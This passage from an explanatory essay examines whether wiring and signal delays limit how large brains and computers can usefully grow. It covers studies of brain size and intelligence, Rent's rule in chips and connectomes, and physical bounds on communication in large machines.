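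In any case, the expected bend is very slight. If capacity grows as the 0.67 power of size, as in the earlier illustration, the slope would be only 16 percent lower at a brain volume of 1,447 cubic centimeters than at 859, the range in a Swiss sample of 138 adults. Nave and colleagues' estimate of the average slope is uncertain by roughly 10 percent either way, and a change in slope is much harder to measure than an average, so their sample is too small to detect such a bend.

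Men have larger brains on average, but Nave and colleagues found only small sex differences on the cognitive tests. They suggest that other features may compensate, such as a thicker cortex in women. The correlation between brain size and test performance was about the same in women (0.16) and men (0.15). *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence*, however, reports a significant difference between the sexes in UK Biobank and no significant correlation for men in two other cohorts.

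These data also don't show the predicted slower responses in larger brains. Among 13,292 people, reaction time was not significantly related to brain volume. But a brain with 16 percent more volume is only about 5 percent wider. If a signal takes 26 milliseconds to travel 10 centimeters, making that path 5 percent longer adds 1.3 milliseconds, far too little to detect in a test where people match symbols and press a button.

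### Connections between the hemispheres

If delay makes the hemispheres specialize, as Ringo conjectured, larger brains should have relatively fewer connections between the hemispheres. Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, tested this in the Swiss sample of 69 women and 69 men. They used diffusion MRI to reconstruct fiber paths as streamlines, then counted the streamlines joining 90 regions. The table below compares the smaller half of the brains with the larger half.

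| | Smaller brains | Larger brains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brain volume (cm³) | 1,089 | 1,264 | +16% |
| Streamlines between hemispheres | 129,000 | 142,000 | +10% |
| Streamlines within hemispheres | 589,000 | 706,000 | +20% |
| Ratio of between to within | 0.218 | 0.201 | −8% |

Across all 138 people, the ratio fell as brain volume rose, with a correlation of −0.26. The conjecture predicts this, but sex could also explain it. The half with smaller brains had 55 women and 14 men, and the half with larger brains had 14 women and 55 men. Within each sex, the correlation was much weaker, −0.12 for women and −0.08 for men, and neither was statistically significant. But with only 69 people in each group, a correlation has to be at least about 0.24 in size to reach significance, so the study could easily miss a modest effect of brain size.

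Hänggi and colleagues argue that brain size is the cause. When they split each sex into smaller and larger brains, the number of streamlines rose significantly more within hemispheres than between them. But they compared raw counts, and there are more than four times as many streamlines within hemispheres as between them. If both counts grew by 16 percent, the number within hemispheres would rise by about 94,000 and the number between them by about 21,000. So the difference could be significant even if the ratio between the counts had not changed.

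The comparison of 27 women and 27 men with matching brain sizes is more convincing. The pattern of connections did not differ between the sexes, which counts against a large effect of sex alone. But because the two groups had brains of the same size, the comparison does not show that the ratio falls with brain size.

The largest brains do not fit the prediction well either. The ratio rose with volume among the smallest and largest brains and fell only in between. When Hänggi and colleagues left out the 12 smallest and 18 largest brains, the correlation strengthened to −0.39. This figure exaggerates the support for the conjecture because they chose the cutoffs from the shape of the curve. The conjecture also predicts the greatest losses in the large brains they left out.

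Streamlines in diffusion imaging are a computer's reconstructions of routes, not axons, and a thicker bundle may have more axons or only wider ones. Larger brains also give the software more starting points, which raises all the streamline counts. Long routes are harder to follow, so the software may miss more of the connections between hemispheres in a large brain. With a method less prone to this error, the correlation between brain volume and the ratio weakened from −0.26 to −0.19.

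*General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) confirms that streamline counts closely follow brain size. Among the 38,824 adults it covers, the counts had a correlation of 0.80 with total brain volume. Correcting the counts for the volume of each region cut their average association with cognitive ability from 0.10 to 0.03. Connections within and between the hemispheres both contributed to the uncorrected association, so a relative shortage of either kind could plausibly matter.

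Hänggi and colleagues also avoided streamlines by using the ratio of the corpus callosum's volume to that of the rest of the white matter. This ratio had a stronger correlation with brain size, −0.41. But they measured the callosum in a slab 5 millimeters thick, which in effect measures its cross-sectional area. Area grows more slowly than volume, so a 16 percent increase in brain volume would lower the ratio by about 5 percent even if connections between and within the hemispheres grew equally.

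The same problem affects their comparison across species, which divides callosal area by brain size. The ratio varied 11-fold among elephants, humans, carnivores, other primates and rodents. Enlarging a rat's brain to the size of an elephant's without changing its shape would reduce the ratio about 14-fold. Fiber counts are better evidence. Hänggi and colleagues cite Olivares and colleagues, who found that the number of callosal fibers per cortical cell falls as brain mass increases in seven mammals, from rats to horses and humans.

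It is less clear whether fewer links make the hemispheres more specialized. Hänggi and colleagues cite two studies in which people with smaller brains relied less strongly on the left hemisphere for language. They also note that elephants favor one side when moving their trunks and whales favor one side when feeding, but they know of no research on specialization in the brains of either.

### Why a plateau in size is not a plateau in usefulness

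Large mammals have smaller brains than a simple power law predicts, which may be another sign of diminishing returns. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) compared brain and body mass in 1,504 mammals and found that the scaling exponent declines by about 0.04 for each tenfold increase in body mass. Brain mass therefore rises more and more slowly as body mass increases.

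Venditti and colleagues tested whether wiring could explain the curve. For 104 species, they added the average path length in each brain's network to their model, but this made no significant difference and the curve remained. Gray and white matter each showed the same curve, which they would not expect if thicker axons or more myelin were the cause. They call these results preliminary, and path length is only one property of a network. Metabolic rate was related to brain size in 572 mammals, but including it in the model did not remove the curve either.

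A larger study makes wiring an even less likely cause. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found much the same curve across 4,679 species, including birds, fish and insects. Ant brains are too small to have long conduction delays, so such delays cannot explain the curve in ants. In 376 vertebrate species with measurements of many individuals, brain size rose less steeply with body size among individuals of larger species. Once Baker and colleagues accounted for this, the curve between species disappeared. They do not know why larger species have shallower slopes, but in mammals neither neuron number nor metabolic rate explains the curve.

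Even if brain size did level off completely, extra tissue might still be useful. A larger brain needs more food and a longer childhood, and it makes birth more difficult. Natural selection favors a larger brain only while the benefits exceed these drawbacks. Suppose each added gram of brain raises fitness by 10 units, while the drawbacks of each gram rise from 5 units in a small brain to 15 in a large one. Brain size would stop increasing when the drawbacks reached 10 units, although the next gram would be as useful as the first. A species that could get food more easily could then evolve a larger brain without any change in its wiring.

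Body size can also change for reasons that have little to do with thinking. A whale may benefit from a larger body without needing a proportionally larger brain. The curve therefore shows how brain size varies with body size, but it is weak evidence of what animals would gain from larger brains.

Primates show no sign of having reached a limit. Venditti and colleagues estimate that brain mass increased along more than 80 percent of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass increased along less than 65 percent. On the branch leading to humans, brain size relative to body size evolved 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. This suggests that the benefits of larger brains repeatedly outweighed the disadvantages, but the benefit of each added gram could still have been shrinking.

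### Beyond the human range

The claims about an optimum concern primate brains of roughly 2,800 to 3,575 cubic centimeters, a size no living primate reaches. Nave and colleagues' data don't justify extending their straight-line fit to a brain twice the human size, where it would predict a gain of about two standard deviations in test scores.

Measurements within the human range could hardly reveal a peak far above it. If ability followed a parabola with its peak at Hofman's 3,575 cubic centimeters, the slope would fall by 22 percent between 859 and 1,447 cubic centimeters. If ability instead rose as the 0.67 power of brain volume, which never peaks, the slope would fall by 16 percent over the same range. A study would have to detect that small difference even though brain volume explains only a few percent of the variation in scores.

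The mechanisms are easier to test than the optimum. For example, Prothero and Sundsten's model implies that the openings beneath the folds of the cortex shrink relative to its surface as brains get larger. Researchers could check this with scans of monkey, ape and human brains of different sizes. If the openings did not shrink, the model's peak at 2,800 cubic centimeters would lose most of its support, even without a brain of that size to examine.

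## Rent's rule: how wiring grows in brains and in chips

Chip designers also have to fit more and more wires into limited space. Rent's rule describes how the number of connections leaving a block of a network grows with the number of units inside it:

T = t·n^p.

Here n is the number of units in the block, such as logic gates or neurons, T is the number of connections between the block and everything outside it, and t is the average number of connections per unit. The power p is Rent's exponent. When p is 0, blocks of all sizes have the same number of outside connections, and when p is 1, that number grows in proportion to the number of units, as in a network wired at random.

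The table below shows the outside connections of two blocks whose units have four connections each.

| Units in the block | Connections of all units | Leaving the block, p = 0.5 | Leaving the block, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 40 (10%) | 126 (32%) |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 400 (1%) | 4,000 (10%) |

E. F. Rent of IBM described the pattern in two internal memoranda in 1960, and Landman and Russo published it in 1971, according to *A method for validating Rent's rule for technological and biological networks* (Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo, 2017). Rent had counted the terminals on packages of circuitry. *Communication Locality in Computation* (Greenfield, 2010) reports that Landman and Russo found the same pattern inside circuits, with exponents of about 0.5 for regular structures such as memory and up to 0.75 for irregular logic. *Wiring up brains* (Freiberger,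 2010) gives a typical range of 0.45 to 0.75 for computer circuits and notes that nobody had set out to make them follow the pattern.

Greenfield restates a derivation by Phillip Christie and Dirk Stroobandt that explains why the pattern appears. A block has T/n outside connections per unit, so adding a few units, Δn, should add about Δn·T/n more. But some of the new units connect to units already in the block, so only a fraction p of the expected increase remains:

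ΔT = p·(T/n)·Δn.

If p is the same for blocks of every size, the solution is T = t·n^p. The exponent therefore measures how local the connections are. When four equal blocks merge into one, half of their outside connections become internal at p = 0.5, but only 29 percent do at p = 0.75.

The rule usually fails for the largest blocks. A chip has few pins, so a block that covers most of it has fewer outside connections than the formula predicts. Researchers therefore estimate p from smaller blocks.

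### When wires have to get longer

On a flat chip, the perimeter of a square block of n evenly spaced gates grows as n^(1/2). In three dimensions, the surface of a block grows as n^(2/3). Every outside connection has to cross this boundary. Partzsch and Schüffny (2009), in *On the routing complexity of neural network models*, point out that a network scales poorly if its Rent exponent is higher than the boundary's exponent (1/2 on a chip, 2/3 in three dimensions), because wiring takes up a growing fraction of the system and the connections get longer.

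In 1979, W. E. Donath worked out how much longer the wires get on a chip. A simplified version of the argument divides a network of N units into blocks of n. There are N/n blocks, each with about n^p outside connections, so about N·n^(p−1) wires link neighboring blocks of this size. Each wire is roughly as long as a block is wide, or n^(1/2). Together, these wires add about N·n^(p−1/2) to the total length, or n^(p−1/2) per unit. The average wire length then depends on how this contribution changes from blocks of 4 units to blocks of 16, 64 and so on:

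- if p is below 1/2, larger blocks contribute less and less, so the average levels off as the network grows;
- if p is exactly 1/2, blocks of every size contribute equally, so the average grows as the logarithm of N;
- if p is above 1/2, the largest blocks contribute most, so the average grows as N^(p−1/2).

In three dimensions, a block is n^(1/3) wide. The threshold for p is then 2/3, and above it the average wire length grows as N^(p−2/3). These lengths are multiples of the distance between neighboring units. At p = 0.75, a network with 10,000 times as many units has an average wire length ten times as long on a chip but only 2.2 times as long in three dimensions. With random wiring in three dimensions, the average would be 22 times as long.

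Rent's rule also generalizes the earlier calculation of brain volume. If n^p wires of fixed thickness must pass through a cross-section proportional to V^(2/3), then V ∝ n^(3p/2), as long as p is at least 2/3. Random wiring, with p = 1, gives the N^(3/2) rule for neurons whose fibers span the brain. At p = 0.75, volume grows as n^1.125, so doubling the number of units raises the volume per unit by only 9 percent. This exponent is close to the 1.13 that Herculano-Houzel measured for primate brains, including humans. The match may be luck, since p = 0.83 would give 1.24, but the calculation shows that p can exceed 2/3 without wiring quickly dominating a network's volume.

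### A worm, a human brain and a chip

*Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains* (Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues, 2010) compared a standard test circuit for chip design, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and two networks based on human brain scans. One human network, from 259 people, linked regions whose gray matter volumes varied together from person to person. The other came from diffusion scans of five people.

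They estimated two exponents for each network. For the topological exponent, which ignores where the units are, they used software to split the network in half repeatedly, cutting as few connections as possible. They then took the slope of a log-log plot of the number of cut connections against the number of units in each part. For the physical exponent, they placed 5,000 boxes of random size and position over the actual layout and counted the units inside each box and the connections crossing its boundary.

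| Network | Units | Topological exponent | Physical exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 440 gates | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Worm | 277 neurons | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Human, gray matter volumes | 104 regions | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Human, diffusion scans | 1,000 regions | 0.78 | 0.78 |

In theory, the physical exponent of these networks cannot be lower than the topological one, and an efficient layout brings the two close together. By this test, the worm's network and the human network from diffusion scans are laid out efficiently. The chip does much worse, but this is weak evidence about real chips because the test circuit came without a layout. The researchers had to arrange it themselves, and Greenfield acknowledges that others had found a better arrangement.

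To see whether the networks used as little wire as possible, Bassett and colleagues kept the units in place and reconnected them with the shortest possible links. They also rewired each network at random. The table shows the average connection length as a multiple of the spacing between neighboring units.

| Network | Shortest links | Actual | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1.2 | 7.8 | 10.9 |
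| Worm | 1.3 | 53.3 | 88.4 |
| Human, gray matter volumes | 1.9 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Human, diffusion scans | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10.9 |

All four networks use less wire than random ones but more than the minimum. Using the shortest links also lowered the topological exponents to between 0.43 and 0.59. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the extra wire in brains and chips makes a more complex network possible. They suggest that higher exponents go with greater computing capacity in brains, as is the case in chips.

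This conclusion is plausible, but the test does not show how much wire the brain could save while doing the same work. Reconnecting the units creates a different network, which might not work for a worm. Moving the units while keeping their connections would be a fairer test of waste. The researchers also did not measure what either brain gains from its long links.

The exponents are weaker evidence than the wire lengths. A large random network should have an exponent of 1, but the randomly rewired versions of these small networks had topological exponents of only 0.79 to 0.86. The worm's exponent of 0.77 ± 0.06 is therefore hard to distinguish from the 0.79 of its random version. The estimate also depends on the method. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues obtained 0.67 for the worm by repeatedly splitting the network and up to 0.92 by grouping neurons that are few steps apart.

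### Predicting white matter from one species

Bassett and colleagues also used the human exponents to predict how white matter volume, W, grows with gray matter volume, G, across mammals. They assumed that the number of units is proportional to G and that the number of connections is proportional to the cross-section of the white matter, W^(2/3). Under Rent's rule, W is then proportional to G^(3p/2). White matter should therefore grow as G^1.24 if the physical exponent, p, is 0.83, and as G^1.17 if it is 0.78. Across mammals, Zhang and Sejnowski had measured a growth exponent of 1.23, and Bush and Allman 1.28.

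This result is striking for a calculation based on one species, but the better prediction comes from the gray matter network, where a link is only a correlation between the volumes of two brain regions. Bassett and colleagues suggest that the diffusion network gives a lower value because diffusion scans tend to miss long connections.

An earlier paper by Valeriu Beiu and Walid Ibrahim treated the white matter exponent as Rent's exponent. Greenfield objects that this confuses the volume of the wires with their number. White matter can grow faster than gray matter because the connections get longer, even if their number grows more slowly.

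The formula works less well when the units are neurons. White matter in rodents grows as the 2.01 power of the number of neurons, which would require a Rent exponent of 1.34, above the maximum of 1. The formula assumes that a given cross-section always holds the same number of connections, but rodent axons get thicker as the brain grows. Primate axons hardly thicken, and their white matter exponent of 1.08 corresponds to a more reasonable Rent exponent of 0.72. A single Rent exponent is therefore unlikely to explain white matter in all mammals.

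### Fly brains and model networks

Rent's rule can be tested in the fly brain at the level of individual neurons and synapses. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* treats each named region as a block. It measures the amount of computation by counting the sites where neurons release their signals, and measures outside connections by counting the neurons with synapses both inside and outside the region. Almost all regions had exponents of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, the range typical of human-made systems packed as tightly as possible. The ellipsoid body fell just outside this range, perhaps because many of its cells connect to every other cell of their own type, which creates many synapses but few outside connections.

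Scheffer (2021) concluded in *Physical Design of Biological Systems*, a talk to chip designers, that brains offer no new insight into how to arrange components, because brains and chips are already similar by Rent's rule. However, the range for this comparison is wide. For a region with 100,000 release sites, exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 and coefficients of 1 to 4 allow about 320 to 12,600 outside connections, and falling within that range is a much easier test than matching a particular exponent.

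Many computer models of neural networks have higher exponents than the fly's regions. Partzsch and Schüffny found about 0.97 for two models of cortical circuits and 0.92 for a model of object recognition. A fourth model, in which neurons connect to cells around a branching point some distance away, had exponents between 0.83 and 0.90. If a three-dimensional network grew a thousandfold, its average wire would become eight times as long with an exponent of 0.97, and 1.8 times as long with an exponent of 0.75.

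Partzsch and Schüffny trace the high exponents mainly to random connections between individual neurons, which modelers often use when they lack detailed data. The result is therefore a reason for caution about enlarging such models, not evidence that real brains are wired this way. They also ask whether neurons are sparser in larger mammals to make room for more complex wiring. If so, the loosely packed cortex of a large rodent might have an advantage that its neuron count doesn't reflect.

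### Evidence from newer connectomes

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In *Geometric Scaling Law in Real Neuronal Networks*, Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2024) used connectomes of a fly larva, the central part of an adult fly's brain and a whole adult brain to measure how the probability of a connection falls with the distance between two neurons. The probability was inversely proportional to distance raised to the power 0.75, 0.85 and 0.70 respectively, so neurons ten times as far apart were only five to seven times less likely to connect. The study did not estimate Rent's exponent.

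This decline is very slow. If neurons filled a three-dimensional space evenly and distance alone determined their connections, Rent's exponent would be below 1 only if the probability of a connection fell faster than the inverse cube of distance. Taken at face value, the new data therefore imply an exponent close to 1, well above the range for the fly's regions.

The conflict probably arises because Zhang and colleagues measured distance between cell bodies, which in insects lie in an outer layer away from most synapses. Two neurons can have distant cell bodies but branches that meet in the same small region. The analysis by region uses synapse positions, so it is a better guide to how much wiring has to cross a boundary.

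Distance also affects which neurons connect more in some parts of the fly's brain than in others. *Inferring Latent Geometries in Weighted Spatio-Functional Networks* (2026) estimates this effect in 13 brain systems, using a connectome of 139,255 neurons. In the antennal lobes, which process smells, neurons connect mainly according to the type of odor receptor involved, and distance matters little. A single Rent exponent for the whole brain would average over these different wiring patterns.

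For mammals, the data are still too limited. The mouse and human samples in *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure* (2024) are about a millimeter across and contain a tiny fraction of each brain's neurons. Researchers cannot trace the many connections between a block in such a sample and neurons outside the sample. *The fractal brain*, a review, leaves open whether Rent's rule applies to the mammalian neocortex at all. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces a complete connectome of a male fly and describes work on a portion of the mouse brain, but says that modeling all 86 billion human neurons remains out of reach.

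### What a shared exponent can hide

The human exponents describe connections between regions. Dividing the cortex's 16 billion neurons into 1,000 regions would put 16 million in each, and the scans don't show the wiring inside them. Rent's rule might hold with the same exponent down to single neurons, but it need not. Partzsch and Schüffny built a network in which small, fully connected groups were linked only to neighboring groups, and no single power law described both levels. In the human networks, a link between two regions also counts as one connection, although it may contain thousands of axons.

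Neurons have far more connections than logic gates do. Scheffer gives an average of 143 inputs and 143 outputs for a neuron in the fly's brain. At p = 0.75, a block of 10,000 such neurons would have 286,000 outside connections, compared with 4,000 for a block of gates with four connections each. The exponent p, which describes how fast wiring grows, is the same for both networks, but the neurons would need about 70 times as many wires because their coefficient t is larger.

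The large number of partners also makes it less clear what to count. An axon that enters a block and branches to reach 50 neurons could count as 50 connections or as one. *Network-driven design principles for neuromorphic systems* recommends counting it once, because only one fiber has to cross the boundary. The fly analysis also counts each neuron once, whereas Bassett and colleagues counted every connected pair of neurons in the worm, so similar exponents from these two methods measure slightly different things. *Developing structural constraints on connectivity for biologically embedded neural networks* (Partzsch and Schüffny, 2012) adapted Rent's rule to branching axons to work out which networks could fit in a mammal's brain.

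A chip can also send many messages along the same wire in turn, while an axon carries the signals of only one neuron. If a wire carries a billion bits per second and each nerve pulse is sent as a 40-bit message identifying the neuron it came from, the wire could carry the pulses of 250,000 neurons firing 100 times a second. Sharing saves wire but can add delay, because messages may have to wait until the wire is free.

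Greenfield therefore reformulates Rent's rule for chips with many processors, replacing the number of wires leaving a block with the amount of data leaving it. The exponent then depends on the software as well as the circuit. With an exponent of 0.4, the data each part of the chip has to pass along hardly grows as the chip gets larger, but at 0.7 it grows severalfold. Sharing wires lets a chip change its pattern of communication without changing its wiring, but long-distance communication is still a burden.

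Wires on a modern chip run in several metal layers above the logic gates, so adding a wire does not directly take space from a gate. In a brain, axons and cell bodies share the same volume, so growth in wiring could reduce the number of neurons that fit.

### A common exponent without a common limit

*Evolution of Brains and Computers* interprets the shared exponent as convergent design, in which the need to limit wiring pushed evolution and engineers toward similar solutions. This is a reasonable explanation of why brains and chips both follow Rent's rule, because Christie and Stroobandt's derivation requires only that connections be similarly local at every scale, and natural selection and chip designers both favor short connections.

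But many networks that do no computing also follow the rule. *Embedding of biological distribution networks with differing environmental constraints* (2016) reports topological exponents of about 0.1 to 0.35 for fungi and the blood vessels of rodent brains. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues used the same splitting software on each network and found 0.72 for the test circuit, 0.73 for the power grid of the western United States and 0.76 for a network of yeast proteins. Sharing an exponent near 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that two systems process information in similar ways.

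Engineers can also choose a different exponent. According to the fly study, human-made systems cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, depending on whether their designers want to make every result visible from outside or to minimize communication. An exponent above the threshold is thus a feature of a particular design. A brain or chip could avoid longer average wires by making its connections more local, though it would lose some long-distance links.

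Rent's rule supports one part of the argument for diminishing returns. If a three-dimensional network keeps an exponent of 0.75 as it grows, each doubling of the number of units makes the average wire 6 percent longer relative to the spacing between units. This percentage is the same at every size, so the rule gives no point where growth should stop. Greenfield notes that the rule has held for circuits with tens of gates to many millions.

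Even if chips and brains had the same Rent exponent, their optimal sizes, if they exist, could be very different because their wires differ in speed, thickness and capacity. A limit that applied to both would have to hold for any exponent, as the lower bounds on communication in a three-dimensional computer do.

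## Which limits bind any machine made of wires?

A machine with faster wires would escape some of the limits on large brains but not others. Some limits come from a species' inherited body plan. Others come from neurons, because axons are slow, synapses take milliseconds and each cell has only one axon. The rest apply to any machine built in three-dimensional space, where components take up room and no signal travels faster than light.

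| Argument | Cause | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| White matter leaves too little room for the rest of the brain (Hofman) | Body plan | Less white matter, as in the elephant |
| The openings beneath the folds close (Prothero and Sundsten) | Body plan | A cortex that is not a folded sheet |
| Neurons get larger as they become more numerous | Body plan, mainly outside primates | The primate way of adding neurons |
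| Signals arrive too late for a rhythm or for the other hemisphere | Neurons | Electrical or optical wires |
| Synapse time and travel time set a best size (Cochrane) | Neurons, for the actual figure | Faster synapses and axons would move it |
| Every long-range neuron needs its own fiber | Neurons | Wires that many units share |
| Wires fill a growing share of the volume | Space and neurons | Thinner or shared wires, or more local connections |
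| Each unit has direct links to a smaller share of the rest | Space | Relays can replace direct links, but they add steps |
| Distant units take longer to reach | Space | Nothing, except fewer or smaller units |

Wiring volume has two causes. The first applies to any machine, because every wire takes up room, whatever its material. *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers* (2011) applies the geometry Braitenberg used for nerve fibers to copper wires. If the average wire is about as long as the machine is wide, the machine's width must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of wires. With wires 0.3 millimeters apart, as on a circuit board, a million wires need a machine 35 centimeters wide, and a billion need one 11 meters wide. The second cause, the minimum thickness of an axon, applies only to neurons, because stray openings of ion channels would make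 a much thinner axon unreliable.

### Why communication time grows with the number of units

The limit that no material can remove follows from a short geometric argument. Vitanyi (1987), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, gives it for n units that each have a volume of 1:

- the units need a total volume of at least n;
- the most compact shape is a ball, which has a radius of R = (3n/4π)^(1/3);
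- a ball of half that radius has an eighth of the volume, so at most about an eighth of the units lie within R/2 of any given unit;
- a signal with a maximum speed of c therefore needs at least R/(2c) to get from any unit to most of the others.

Since R grows as n^(1/3), so does the time all the units need to exchange signals. With a thousand times as many units, this takes at least ten times as long. The argument assumes that units have a minimum size, that signals have a maximum speed and that space has three dimensions. It assumes nothing about the wires, which could have no volume and pass through everything, so it also covers optical fiber and laser beams.

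An earlier lecture by Vitanyi, *Non-Sequential Computation and Laws of Nature* (1986), used the bound to argue against a proposal for solving problems such as finding the shortest round trip through many cities. The proposal called for a tree of processors, one for each candidate solution. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has 2^100 candidates. If each processor filled one cubic millimeter, the machine would be slightly larger than the Earth, and light would take 22 milliseconds to travel from its center to its surface. With 200 choices, the same trip would take almost eight years.

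Adding long-distance links does not remove the bound, because a network with fewer steps between units needs longer wires. Vitanyi proved that if all links in a network play equivalent roles, the average wire is at least 7R/(16D) long, where R is the radius and D is the number of steps between the two units farthest apart. If every unit connects to every other, D is 1 and the average wire is at least 7/16 as long as the radius. In a three-dimensional grid where units connect only to their neighbors, wires can stay short at any size, but D grows as n^(1/3).

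The Connection Machine, a 1980s computer with 65,536 processors, linked its 4,096 chips in a compromise arrangement called a hypercube, so that a message needed at most 12 steps. A hypercube with a billion chips would need at most 30 steps, but its minimum average wire length would be 26 times as great.

Networks with links of different lengths can do better on average. A branching tree has few steps and a short average wire, because most of its links are near the tips and only a few near the trunk are long. But a signal between distant parts still has to travel the full distance between them.

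In *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, Bilardi and Preparata (1993) considered machines that have reached the physical limits on signal speed and device size. They concluded that only networks linking neighbors, such as a square mesh, can keep growing. Such a machine would consist of modules of limited size, each of which would synchronize its own parts. Magrou and colleagues expect that areas in very large brains would similarly connect mainly to their neighbors.

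### What distance does to parallel speedup

Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, extended the argument from single messages to whole computations. A problem with I inputs, K outputs and T elementary steps takes a machine in d dimensions a time at least proportional to the largest of

I^(1/d), K^(1/d) and T^(1/(d+1)).

The first two terms reflect the space that inputs and outputs take up. The third comes from counting the units that can contribute to a result. In time t, signals can arrive only from units within a distance proportional to t. In three dimensions, the number of these units grows as t³. Each can complete a number of steps proportional to t, so together they complete at most about t⁴ steps. A result that depends on T steps therefore takes time of at least about T^(1/4), or T^(1/3) on a flat machine.

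Suppose a job of a trillion steps divides evenly among the processors, and signals must then cross the machine once to combine the results. Suppose also that a signal passes one processor in the time of one step. The times below are in steps and leave out the constants.

| Processors | Working time | Crossing time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,100 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
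| 1 trillion | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |

The job takes five times as long on a trillion processors as on a billion. The larger machine could avoid this slowdown by giving the job to a billion neighboring processors and using the others for something else. Distance therefore limits how many processors can usefully share one job, without limiting how large a machine can usefully be. The same distinction weakened Cochrane's model, which assumed that every signal had to reach the whole brain. Larger jobs can also use more processors, in proportion to T^(3/4).

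Markov (2014) argues in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that Fisher's result undermines Gustafson's law, which assumes that N processors can speed up a suitably large job N-fold. But Fisher's bound still allows a speedup close to N if the job grows faster than the machine. With N processors, the job must have at least about N^(4/3) steps, so that each processor has enough work to fill the time signals take to cross the machine.

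Distance limits how fast a machine can multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers. Markov notes that in a model that ignores distance, the time to multiply two n-by-n matrices can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (Stout, 2024) shows that in real space the time must grow at least as fast as n^(2/3), because the n² numbers take up room, and that a three-dimensional mesh can achieve this rate. For n = 1 million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and n^(2/3) is 10,000.

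Distance can also favor parallel machines. A single processor with a large memory has to fetch much of its data from far away. If 1,000 processors divide the same memory, each has a region a tenth as wide, so it can fetch local data in a tenth of the time. For work that stays local, the machine could be up to 10,000 times as fast as the single processor. Without the delays caused by distance, it could be at most 1,000 times as fast, because one processor could do the work of each in turn. Bilardi and Preparata (1995), in *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation*, proved that speedups greater than the number of processors are possible in linear arrays and flat meshes. Brains probably benefit in the same way, because their synapses both store and process information.

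Another way to cope with delay is to work on other tasks while waiting for a reply. Bilardi and Preparata argued in an earlier paper that this is ultimately infeasible. A likely reason is that longer delays require each unit to store more tasks, which takes up room and moves the units farther apart.

These bounds describe how time grows, so they do not show whether existing machines are large enough for distance to matter. *Supercomputers as a Continous Medium* (2024) concludes that supercomputers are approaching that point. It predicts that the speed of light will limit even much denser machines on tasks such as the fast Fourier transform, in which every output depends on every input. However, its model bases distance on the machine's floor area, and the paper notes that the network's layout would reflect real delays more closely.

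### Delay in seconds and delay in steps

An axon that conducts at 10 meters per second takes 10 milliseconds to carry a signal 10 centimeters across a human brain. Light would cover the same distance in a third of a nanosecond, about 30 million times faster, so almost all of the brain's delay comes from its neurons rather than from the speed of light.

Light in an optical fiber travels at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so it crosses a 100-meter hall in 0.5 microseconds. The axon's signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain, which is 20,000 times longer. But a processor with a 1 GHz clock completes 500 cycles while the light crosses the hall, whereas the brain's crossing time is only about ten times as long as a nerve pulse. Relative to the speed of each system's parts, crossing the hall therefore takes about 50 times longer than crossing the brain.

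Anders Sandberg used a similar comparison in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), a review of the physical limits on very large computers. *Matrioshka Brains*, a set of course notes, gives Sandberg's measure as

S = size / (time per step × signal speed).

The parts can work as a single unit when S is low, but when it is high, much of the machine works with old information about the rest. Sandberg gives the human brain an S of 1, using a signal speed of 100 meters per second. That speed is optimistic, since Wang estimates that even the fastest signals take 2 to 5 milliseconds to cross the brain.

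| System | Crossing time | One step | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, signals at 100 m/s | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 |
| Brain, signals at 10 m/s | 10 ms | 1 ms | 10 |
| Chip, 1 cm wide | 0.3 ns | 1 ns | 0.3 |
| Hall, 100 m wide | 500 ns | 1 ns | 500 |
| Planet, 12,000 km wide | 40 ms | 1 ns | 40 million |

The chip and planet figures are based on Sandberg's later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* Markov reports that a clock cycle has become far too short for a signal to cross the whole chip, so the chip's S is probably too low for modern designs.

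The hall is faster than the brain despite its higher S. If its processors slowed to one step every 50 nanoseconds, S would fall to 10, the same as for the brain with slower axons, and the hall would still run 20,000 times as fast. Returning the processors to 1 GHz would raise S to 500, but messages would take no longer and each processor would do more work between them. Two processors on opposite sides of the hall could exchange a million messages and replies a second, compared with 50 for two brain regions 10 milliseconds apart. Digital hardware therefore has much shorter delays than the brain, but jobs that need constant exchanges across the hall cannot use most of its processors' speed.

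Nick Bostrom emphasizes the absolute advantage of electronic systems in *Superintelligence* (2014). If any two parts of a system must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain with the fastest axons could be at most about 0.1 cubic meters, while an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet. The limit for brains is still about 80 times the volume of a human brain and far above Hofman's optimum, but it assumes that all long connections are as fast as the widest axons. Axons that wide would take up a great deal of space.

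Sandberg is more concerned with relative delay, S. To keep S near 1, a computer with nanosecond steps could have a radius of only about 15 centimeters, and one the size of a planet could take only 25 steps a second. The post therefore proposes a hierarchy in which small groups of processors stay synchronized internally and exchange results more slowly with the rest. It concludes that a larger computer always has more total capacity, and the speed of light limits its size only if the parts must stay synchronized.

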